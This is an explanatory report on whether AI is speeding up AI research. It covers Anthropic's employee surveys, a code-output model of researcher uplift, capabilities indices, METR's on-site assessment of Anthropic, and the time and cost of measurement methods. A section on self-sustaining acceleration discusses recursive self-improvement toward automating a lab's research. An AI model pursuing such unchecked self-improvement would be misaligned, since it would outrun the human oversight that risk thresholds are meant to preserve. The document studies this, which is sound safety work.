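In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI R&D. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey gives little evidence about the level of risk.

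Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random and all had given the same answer, about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed. The answer options were also too coarse, which a larger survey would not have fixed. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance of automation and someone who saw a 0.1% chance would have given the same answer. A company that wants to show a risk is very low needs to distinguish between those two views.

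Anthropic also told employees that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might encourage answers that made the model look less capable.

Five employees at first gave an answer other than "<50%". Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant, and four changed their answer to "<50%". The fifth never answered the question directly, so the claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold was not quite accurate. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But a company that rechecks only the worrying answers will leave mistakes in the reassuring ones uncorrected.

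METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of research.

Anthropic's next survey, in March 2026, was larger and asked about uplift. The median respondent among 130 members of its research teams estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The survey asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude many Cadillac tasks if respondents followed the instruction.

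The median was higher than in METR's survey, perhaps because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and more practice with it. They may also have been more inclined to think well of their company's product. Without a trial, nobody can tell how much each reason contributed. Kwa (2026) estimates from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents alone raised their output about 2.5 times. He doubts that the company's AI progress sped up as much, since progress also depends on computing power.

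## Is AI speeding up AI progress?

AI is probably speeding up AI progress, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's records for eleven weeks and estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. The estimate is rough, and outsiders cannot see most of the best evidence behind it.

METR tried to estimate the R&D speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress. The speed-up is usually smaller than researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, because progress also depends on computing power.

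### Why faster researchers are not enough

Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If a team has enough computing power for ten experiments a week and AI lets it prepare thirty, it can still run only ten. The team benefits from choosing the most promising ten and fixing more bugs beforehand, but it won't learn three times as much. Preparing experiments faster also doesn't shorten one that runs for two weeks. Other work that AI can't speed up limits the overall speedup too, as Amdahl's law shows.

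### Eight times the code

In July 2026, Kwa calculated what a rise in code output implies for researcher uplift. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa's simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for how inputs combine into output:

Y = C^β × O^(1 − β)

Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, so Y is the square root of C × O. If C rises eightfold and O stays the same, Y rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

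The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work (how easily one can replace the other) is 1. Nobody knows the true value, so Kwa repeated the calculation with several others.

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
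| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code is worth little, and researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely quick, which would also leave them much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers move most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code output has risen about 7.4 times. If output had risen 30 times, the choice of elasticity would matter a great deal.

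The calculation also rules out the most pessimistic case, an elasticity of zero. In that case, every piece of code would need its full share of other work, and code output could never have more than doubled.

The uplift estimate depends much more on β, the share of their time researchers used to spend coding, than on the elasticity. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it.

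### What if the extra code is worth less?

When the number of lines of code grows eightfold, the amount of useful code may grow less. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, such as a quick script for a chart, and less with code that could ruin an expensive training run. When Kwa modelled these two kinds of code separately, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the uncertainty was large. If that also holds at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's model gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. He doubts that verbosity explains much more than that. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next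 two quarters. A switch from human to AI style cannot explain most of this later growth.

A third possibility is that much of the extra code is for Cadillac tasks. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Suppose half of Anthropic's code is for such tasks and is worth a tenth as much as normal code. The eightfold rise in code would then be worth 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 times the old output, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would fall to 2.1.

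The figure could also be too low. For example, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

### From output to progress

To convert researcher uplift into an R&D speed-up, Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

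R&D speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

Isolating the effect of AI requires holding computing power fixed, which makes the second term 1. An uplift of 2.83 then gives a speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift of about 3.5.

| Researcher uplift | R&D speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 3.5 | 2 |
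| 12 | 3.9 |

The exponents are also guesses. If the labour exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.55, Kwa's uplift would give a speed-up of 1.5, and if it were 0.7, the speed-up would be 2.1.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from spring 2026, starts from a lower uplift than 2.83. It estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. Even if AI had helped equally with everything else researchers do, the R&D speed-up would have been only 1.3. The essay predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, so better models may explain part of the difference from Kwa's figure.

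Computing power is also growing quickly. Kwa says it triples every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies effective research input by about 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, total research input would be about five times as large, but AI would account for only a factor of two. A company that tracks only AI's contribution could therefore underestimate how fast its models are about to improve.

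### How a capabilities index works

These calculations predict a speed-up from inputs. The alternative is to measure how quickly models improve. No single benchmark stays useful for long enough to do this, so a capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best known, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

An index of this kind gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. In a simplified version, a model of ability a scores

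1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

on a benchmark of difficulty d. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The table gives the expected scores of two models.

| | Easy benchmark (d = 0) | Medium (d = 2) | Hard (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (a = 1) | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Newer model (a = 3) | 95% | 73% | 27% |

A computer estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common. When scores on an easy benchmark approach the maximum, harder benchmarks can still distinguish between models.

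The choice of benchmarks affects the result. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that a model does on its own, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's index. He gives Anthropic's index more weight for judging whether AI can speed up its own development. That seems reasonable, but an index with more coding could also accelerate because Anthropic has concentrated on coding.

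The size of an index point is arbitrary, so stretching the top of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration. If models start gaining points twice as fast, that doesn't mean their usefulness is growing twice as fast.

### Testing for a change of slope

The simplest test for acceleration is to fit one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. If a company's models gained 15 points a year before the date and 30 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 2.

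The result can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break. Anthropic tried several dates in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a report published with the model. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next major model, the ratio was 4.3. The later date left very few models to fit the second line, so one strong model had a large effect on it.

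A one-time jump can also look like a lasting speedup. Suppose models gain 15 points every year, but one year an unusually large model adds another 10. The gain that year is 25 points, about 1.7 times the usual rate, and the next year it is 15 again. Only results from later models can distinguish a lasting change from a one-time jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability, rather than relying on a single date. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper and steeper. The paper then compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. A flexible curve can always follow the old data closely, but it predicts new data well only if the trend really bends.

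Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Better training methods can therefore speed up progress whether or not AI helped to invent them, so an index alone can't show whether AI contributed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Separating them takes data from inside a company. Anthropic invited METR to examine its records, and METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, after working there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The blog thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it could examine, which included:

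- benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them
- past data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and its use of computing power
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- code output and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys of AI uplift, by team
- about fifteen interviews with important staff.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers also collected data, did analysis and gave METR feedback throughout. They probably knew the subject better than anyone else, but METR depended on them for some of what it was checking.

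The scores for unreleased models were especially valuable because without them, METR would have had to judge the latest trend from models that Anthropic had developed months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The last of them finished training in September or October.

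METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

METR's overall conclusion is a judgement based on this result and everything else it saw. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval does not include uncertainty about the index and the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

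AI research tends to get harder as people use up the easy improvements, and much past progress came from adding computing power. METR says a large acceleration would therefore be surprising. It would probably take a remarkable increase in other inputs, which AI labour could provide.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Nobody can measure this share directly, because there is no otherwise identical company to Anthropic whose researchers work without AI. METR therefore had to rule out other causes and check whether the remaining evidence was consistent with AI being the main cause.

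It is confident that Anthropic did not start adding computing power for training any faster than before, so faster growth in computing power cannot explain the change. Other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and The Indian Express reports that METR thinks AI's contribution grew over time. This fits the growth in code, much of which came in 2026.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

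According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's uplift is not the same as the company's acceleration. The polls also look like weak evidence under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, by which an uplift of 12 would mean an R&D speed-up of 3.9, well above what METR found. Either the employees overestimated their gains, as programmers did in METR's first trial, or computing power limits progress more than the rule assumes, or both.

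Kwa's calculation is a partly independent check. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's figure of 1.77 is almost the same, although he started from lines of code and METR's main measure was benchmark scores. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but his figure is for the second quarter, and different exponents could easily have given 1.5 or 2.1.

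### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April, the Mythos Preview system card said AI's effect was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's pace of progress. thezvi reports that the September card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

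Doubling matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold for how dangerous automated R&D might become. The threshold applies only to AI's contribution, so a twofold total speed-up does not meet it if part of the speed-up has other causes. The table applies METR's 80% figure to the range of speed-ups METR considers plausible.

| Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 |
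| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 |

METR's central figures therefore put Anthropic just short of an AI-caused doubling, but the uncertainty extends well above and below that level. The word "sustained" adds another difficulty, because a company has to wait to learn whether a faster pace will last. A threshold meant to give warning is less useful if nobody can tell that a model has crossed it until months later.

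Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic already seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's official position, given in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

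Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a report within weeks on the speed of progress and where the company stands against its policy. That report could settle how Anthropic interprets its own threshold, but outsiders won't be able to check the answer unless it includes more of the data.

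### Reasons for doubt

The most serious challenge to the figure of 1.9 is METR's own finding that the acceleration was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make Anthropic's trend the better guide. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's conclusion.

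Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case the measured acceleration would overstate the real one. Suppose its normal rate was 20 points a year, but it gained only 15 a year in that period and then 28. The measured acceleration would be 1.9, but only 1.4 relative to the normal rate.

Another problem is that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to messy ones, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Such grades can also be too generous. In an experiment described in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed a benchmark's tests. A constant error of this kind would not create a false acceleration. But if developers increasingly train models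 on tasks that can be graded automatically, scores on those tasks could rise faster than performance on other tasks.

The objection that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, has become weaker. thezvi accepts that the scores of public models alone could support it. The unreleased models that came later do not fit that pattern, but outsiders cannot test them, so anyone who doubts the trend has to take Anthropic's scores on trust.

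Some forecasters had expected much less. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The evidence that changed the minds of METR's staff deserves some weight because they had expected otherwise, but the redactions keep readers from seeing exactly what persuaded them.

Incentives are harder to assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the same month, and investors may welcome news of fast progress. Withholding evidence that competitors could use to go faster may be good for safety, but it also suits the company.

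METR could equally have underestimated the acceleration. It lists three reasons:

- Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.
- Automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.
- The AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A one-time doubling would bring later advances forward, but I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would require each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, METR, July 2026) discusses a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

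Development time shrinks from one generation of AI to the next if research speed grows by a larger factor than the amount of research required. Suppose each generation doubles researcher uplift. Under Greenblatt's rule, with computing power fixed, research becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If each generation takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.2/1.46, or about 0.82, times as long to develop. If it takes 1.8 times as much research, it takes 1.8/1.46, or about 1.23, times as long.

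| Generation | Months if research gets 1.2 times harder | Months if research gets 1.8 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Third | 8.1 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.7 | 22.5 |

AI helps equally in both columns, but only the left-hand one leads to an explosion. The break-even point is where research gets 1.46 times harder with each generation. This threshold would be higher if the exponent for labour were larger or if a generation of AI more than doubled researcher uplift.

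Growing computing power makes the loop harder to recognise. If a company keeps buying more chips, each generation may arrive sooner even in the right-hand case, but progress would slow once the company could no longer afford more. AIs that do research also run on chips, so the more of these AIs a company runs, the fewer chips it has left for experiments.

METR found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its assessment of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge how close any of the limits might be.

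Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's R&D Automation Index anyway, in a projection quoted by thezvi. He estimates that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work Claude already leads, although choosing research directions has so far been among the slowest parts to change.

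If AI has given research a one-time speed-up, such as doubling its pace, AECI scores should follow a steeper but still straight line. If each generation of AI speeds up the next by enough to create a self-sustaining loop, the line should keep getting steeper, even when computing power grows no faster than before. METR's finding that some growth rates have risen again would fit this second pattern, but a year of scores from a handful of models is probably too little data to distinguish a curve from a steeper line.

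## How long does each measurement take?

Once the software exists, a short Turing test can go from first game to published result in about a month. An assessment inside an AI company takes about three months, a trial of AI tools takes half a year or more, and a small effect may take decades to show up in economic statistics. These delays matter because AI keeps improving in the meantime. If time horizons double every four months, then by the end of a nine-month study, the newest systems will have horizons almost five times as long as those of the systems it tested.

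### Turing tests

The number of verdicts a Turing test needs depends on how small a difference from 50% the testers want to detect. Suppose a model's true win rate is 60%. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of verdicts they need is then

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))²

or about 194. The table gives the results for other win rates. The same numbers apply to win rates equally far below 50%, such as 40% instead of 60%.

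| True win rate | Verdicts | Conversation at 5 minutes each | Conversation at 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 65 hours | 1,560 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 16 hours | about 390 hours |
| 70% | 47 | 4 hours | 94 hours |

Each game needs both a judge and a human witness, which doubles the working time. If each judge gives several verdicts, those verdicts may resemble each other, so the testers will need somewhat more of them.

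Short tests are cheap. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the San Diego experiments, reports offering online participants $13.75 each for a session of about 50 minutes. Jones and Bergen recruited 169 of them, which would have cost about $2,300 before any fees, and kept 576 games. That is about $4 a game, so 194 verdicts would cost about $800. If the games lasted two hours and used experts paid $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in its first trial, 194 verdicts would cost about $116,000.

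The preprint also shows how quickly a short test can be done. The version of GPT-4.5 in the experiments dates from 27 February 2025, and Jones and Bergen released their results at the end of March. In between, they tried out prompts, tested the students, analysed the results and repeated the experiment online. They saved time because they already had a working website. The later paper, with the fifteen-minute games, did not come out until 2026.

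Three trials under the rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet would take 72 hours of interviews, much less than 390 hours, but would produce only nine verdicts on the computer. That may be enough to settle a bet, but it isn't enough to estimate a win rate.

### Human baselines for long tasks

Testing another model on an existing benchmark can take days. The slow part is measuring how long people need for the tasks, because a 16-hour task takes a person 16 hours. Testers can hire many people at once, but nobody will finish in less than two working days. They also need several people per task, since some work much faster than others. Timing three people on each of fifty 16-hour tasks takes

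3 × 50 × 16 = 2,400 hours

which is more than a year of one person's work and costs $360,000 at $150 an hour. METR averages only successful attempts, so if half of them failed, it could need twice as many hours.

Unsurprisingly, most human times for long tasks are estimates. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The extra tasks still made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. That interval can't show whether the estimated human times are right.

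METR has to use long tasks because it needs some that a model fails as well as some that it completes. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not put a tight upper limit on the model's ability.

New tasks also take time to prepare. METR released its first set in March 2025 and an expanded set, Time Horizon 1.1, ten months later, although the added tasks came from an existing collection and mainly had to pass quality checks. METR already called the new set nearly saturated in its progress report for December to February. Results with much longer tasks followed about nine months later, in November.

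Some of the newer tasks are too long to time routinely. In April 2026 METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark of coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. Timing three people on one three-week task would take 360 person-hours. Anthropic expects that AI could do tasks of this length in 2027 if the trend holds.

The time needed for human baselines therefore grows as fast as the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months and tasks have to lengthen at the same rate, the 2,400 hours become 19,200 after one year. No testing organisation is likely to keep paying for that much work.

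Testers can avoid the wait by buying work that people have already finished. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index represent almost 7,000 hours of human work, but freelancers had done most of it before the study began. Buying finished work doesn't reduce the time spent on grading, which people have to repeat for every new model. GDPval's design of 220 tasks, with three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, requires 1,980 judgements per model. If each took 109 minutes, the study's average time for reviewing a piece of work, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours. That is more than the 2,400 hours for the baselines above, which testers have to collect only once.

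### Uplift trials

METR's second trial of AI tools took more than six months from its start in August 2025 to the publication of results on 24 February 2026, not counting any earlier preparation. If the 800 or so tasks took two hours each on average, the developers worked for about 1,600 hours and METR paid them about $80,000. Their work produced software they wanted anyway, unlike work on a benchmark task.

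Chan and colleagues note that, besides pay for participants, a comparison of people with and without AI requires experts in the right field, rules for how they may work with the AI, and matching sets of tasks. They also warn that human performance is harder to reproduce than a model's. A tester can run the same model again next year, but a new group of programmers will have different skills and habits, so repeating the trial may not give comparable results.

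### Economic statistics

Productivity statistics are free to use. The first US estimate usually comes out five or six weeks after a quarter ends, and a revision follows about a month later. Revisions continue for years, and a small effect can take decades to stand out from ordinary variation.

### Assessments inside companies

METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its report on the company a week later. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent about 1,100 hours in total on the work, not counting the time of the Anthropic employees who helped. According to thezvi's post on recursive self-improvement (RSI), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, which the company then redacted.

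The whole process took longer than eleven weeks. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish says Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A second assessment might need less preparation, since METR now knows which records exist and whom to ask.

Other METR publications had longer delays. On 5 November, METR also published its review of the automated R&D section in Anthropic's August risk report. The review assessed the risk from models that existed on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR posted its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March on its website on 19 May, seven weeks after the period ended.

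### Does the result still hold when it appears?

If a study takes m months and time horizons double every d months, the leading horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) during the study. For a nine-month study and a four-month doubling time, that is 2^2.25, or about 4.8. If the best model had a two-hour horizon when the study began, the best models would have a horizon of more than nine hours by the time it came out.

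| Time from start to publication | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 11 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |

The right-hand column would apply if progress slowed to its earlier pace. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January results, predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and the essay said that keeping up that pace would soon be too expensive. Later figures from Anthropic and METR showed no clear slowdown.

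Published figures can go out of date quickly. A footnote in Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the best model's 80% time horizon as one hour and ten minutes. By May 2026, the best figure had passed three hours.

An old result may still be right, though. A finding that AI can do something tends to last, because newer models usually can too, but a finding that AI can't do something may hold only until the next model. GPT-4-Turbo's failure in the New Zealand Turing test and the slowdown in METR's first trial are both findings about what AI could not yet do.

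This is a problem for safety because reassuring results often go out of date. METR's review, for example, covered only the models that Anthropic had in July. By the time the review was public, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express.

A Turing test pass can also become outdated, because people may get better at spotting machines. Jones and Bergen found that their online judges became more accurate as they played more games, although the student judges did not. Judges who learn what a chatbot with a persona sounds like might catch one that would have fooled them a year earlier.

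### How to shorten the delay

The most direct way to measure faster is to record work as it happens instead of setting up a new study each time. OpenAI published its agents' October success rates in November, and Anthropic published its August automation figures in September. METR has used both approaches. On 17 February, it published an analysis of its staff's coding transcripts from January 2026, and a week later it published the results of the trial it had begun in August. The transcript analysis was much quicker, but it lacked the trial's random assignment.

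Chan and colleagues suggest another record that companies could keep up to date, a list of the actions AI may take with and without human approval. If a company let AI start large training runs without asking anyone, the list would show that the same day, though not whether the AI chose the runs well. Time-tracking software could also provide continuous data, if companies can protect employees' privacy.

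Trials can become smaller as the effect of AI grows. Under the usual statistical assumptions, detecting a 50% saving in working time takes about a tenth as many tasks as detecting a 20% saving. If AI makes people three times as fast, as the median respondent to METR's survey claimed, a few dozen tasks might be enough to show it. But a short trial can't measure effects that take months to appear, such as defects in the code.

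Researchers can also forecast what their result would be on the day of publication. The two-hour horizon above would grow to 9.5 hours after nine months if it doubled every four months, or to 4.9 hours if it doubled every seven. This range is wide, but more useful than the original two hours alone. Forecasts can't replace the measurement, as the experts' wrong predictions about METR's first trial showed.

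Companies could help by publishing forecasts of their next model's scores before they finish training it. Outsiders could then tell as soon as the model came out whether progress was faster than its developer had expected. According to thezvi, METR saw such forecasts at Anthropic.

Reporting on unreleased models removes another part of the delay. This is one reason METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the figures the company had published. But outsiders have to take the results on trust.

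More frequent updates may be enough for people who rely on summaries of the evidence, though they can't speed up the underlying studies. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why the *International AI Safety Report* began publishing short updates between its annual editions. Between January and August 2025, the leading 50% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours.

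### Time and cost of each instrument

The costs in the table are rough estimates based on the examples above. They cover participants' pay but not researchers' salaries or the use of AI models.

| Instrument | Calendar time | Human hours | Participants' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, 194 five-minute games | About 1 month | 32 | $800 |
| Turing test, 194 two-hour games with experts | No documented case | About 780 | $116,000 at $150 an hour |
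| Human times for fifty 16-hour tasks | At least 2 working days per attempt, plus months to prepare tasks | 2,400 | $360,000 at $150 an hour |
| Existing benchmark with automatic scoring, new model | Days | Few | None |
| GDPval with human graders, new model | Not reported | About 3,600 | Not reported |
| METR's second uplift trial | More than 6 months | About 1,600 | $80,000 at $50 an hour |
| US productivity statistics | 5 to 6 weeks after each quarter, with revisions for years | None for users | None for users |
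| Company records of AI use | About 1 month | Few after the system is set up | None |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 12 weeks, plus preparation | About 1,100, plus Anthropic's staff | None |
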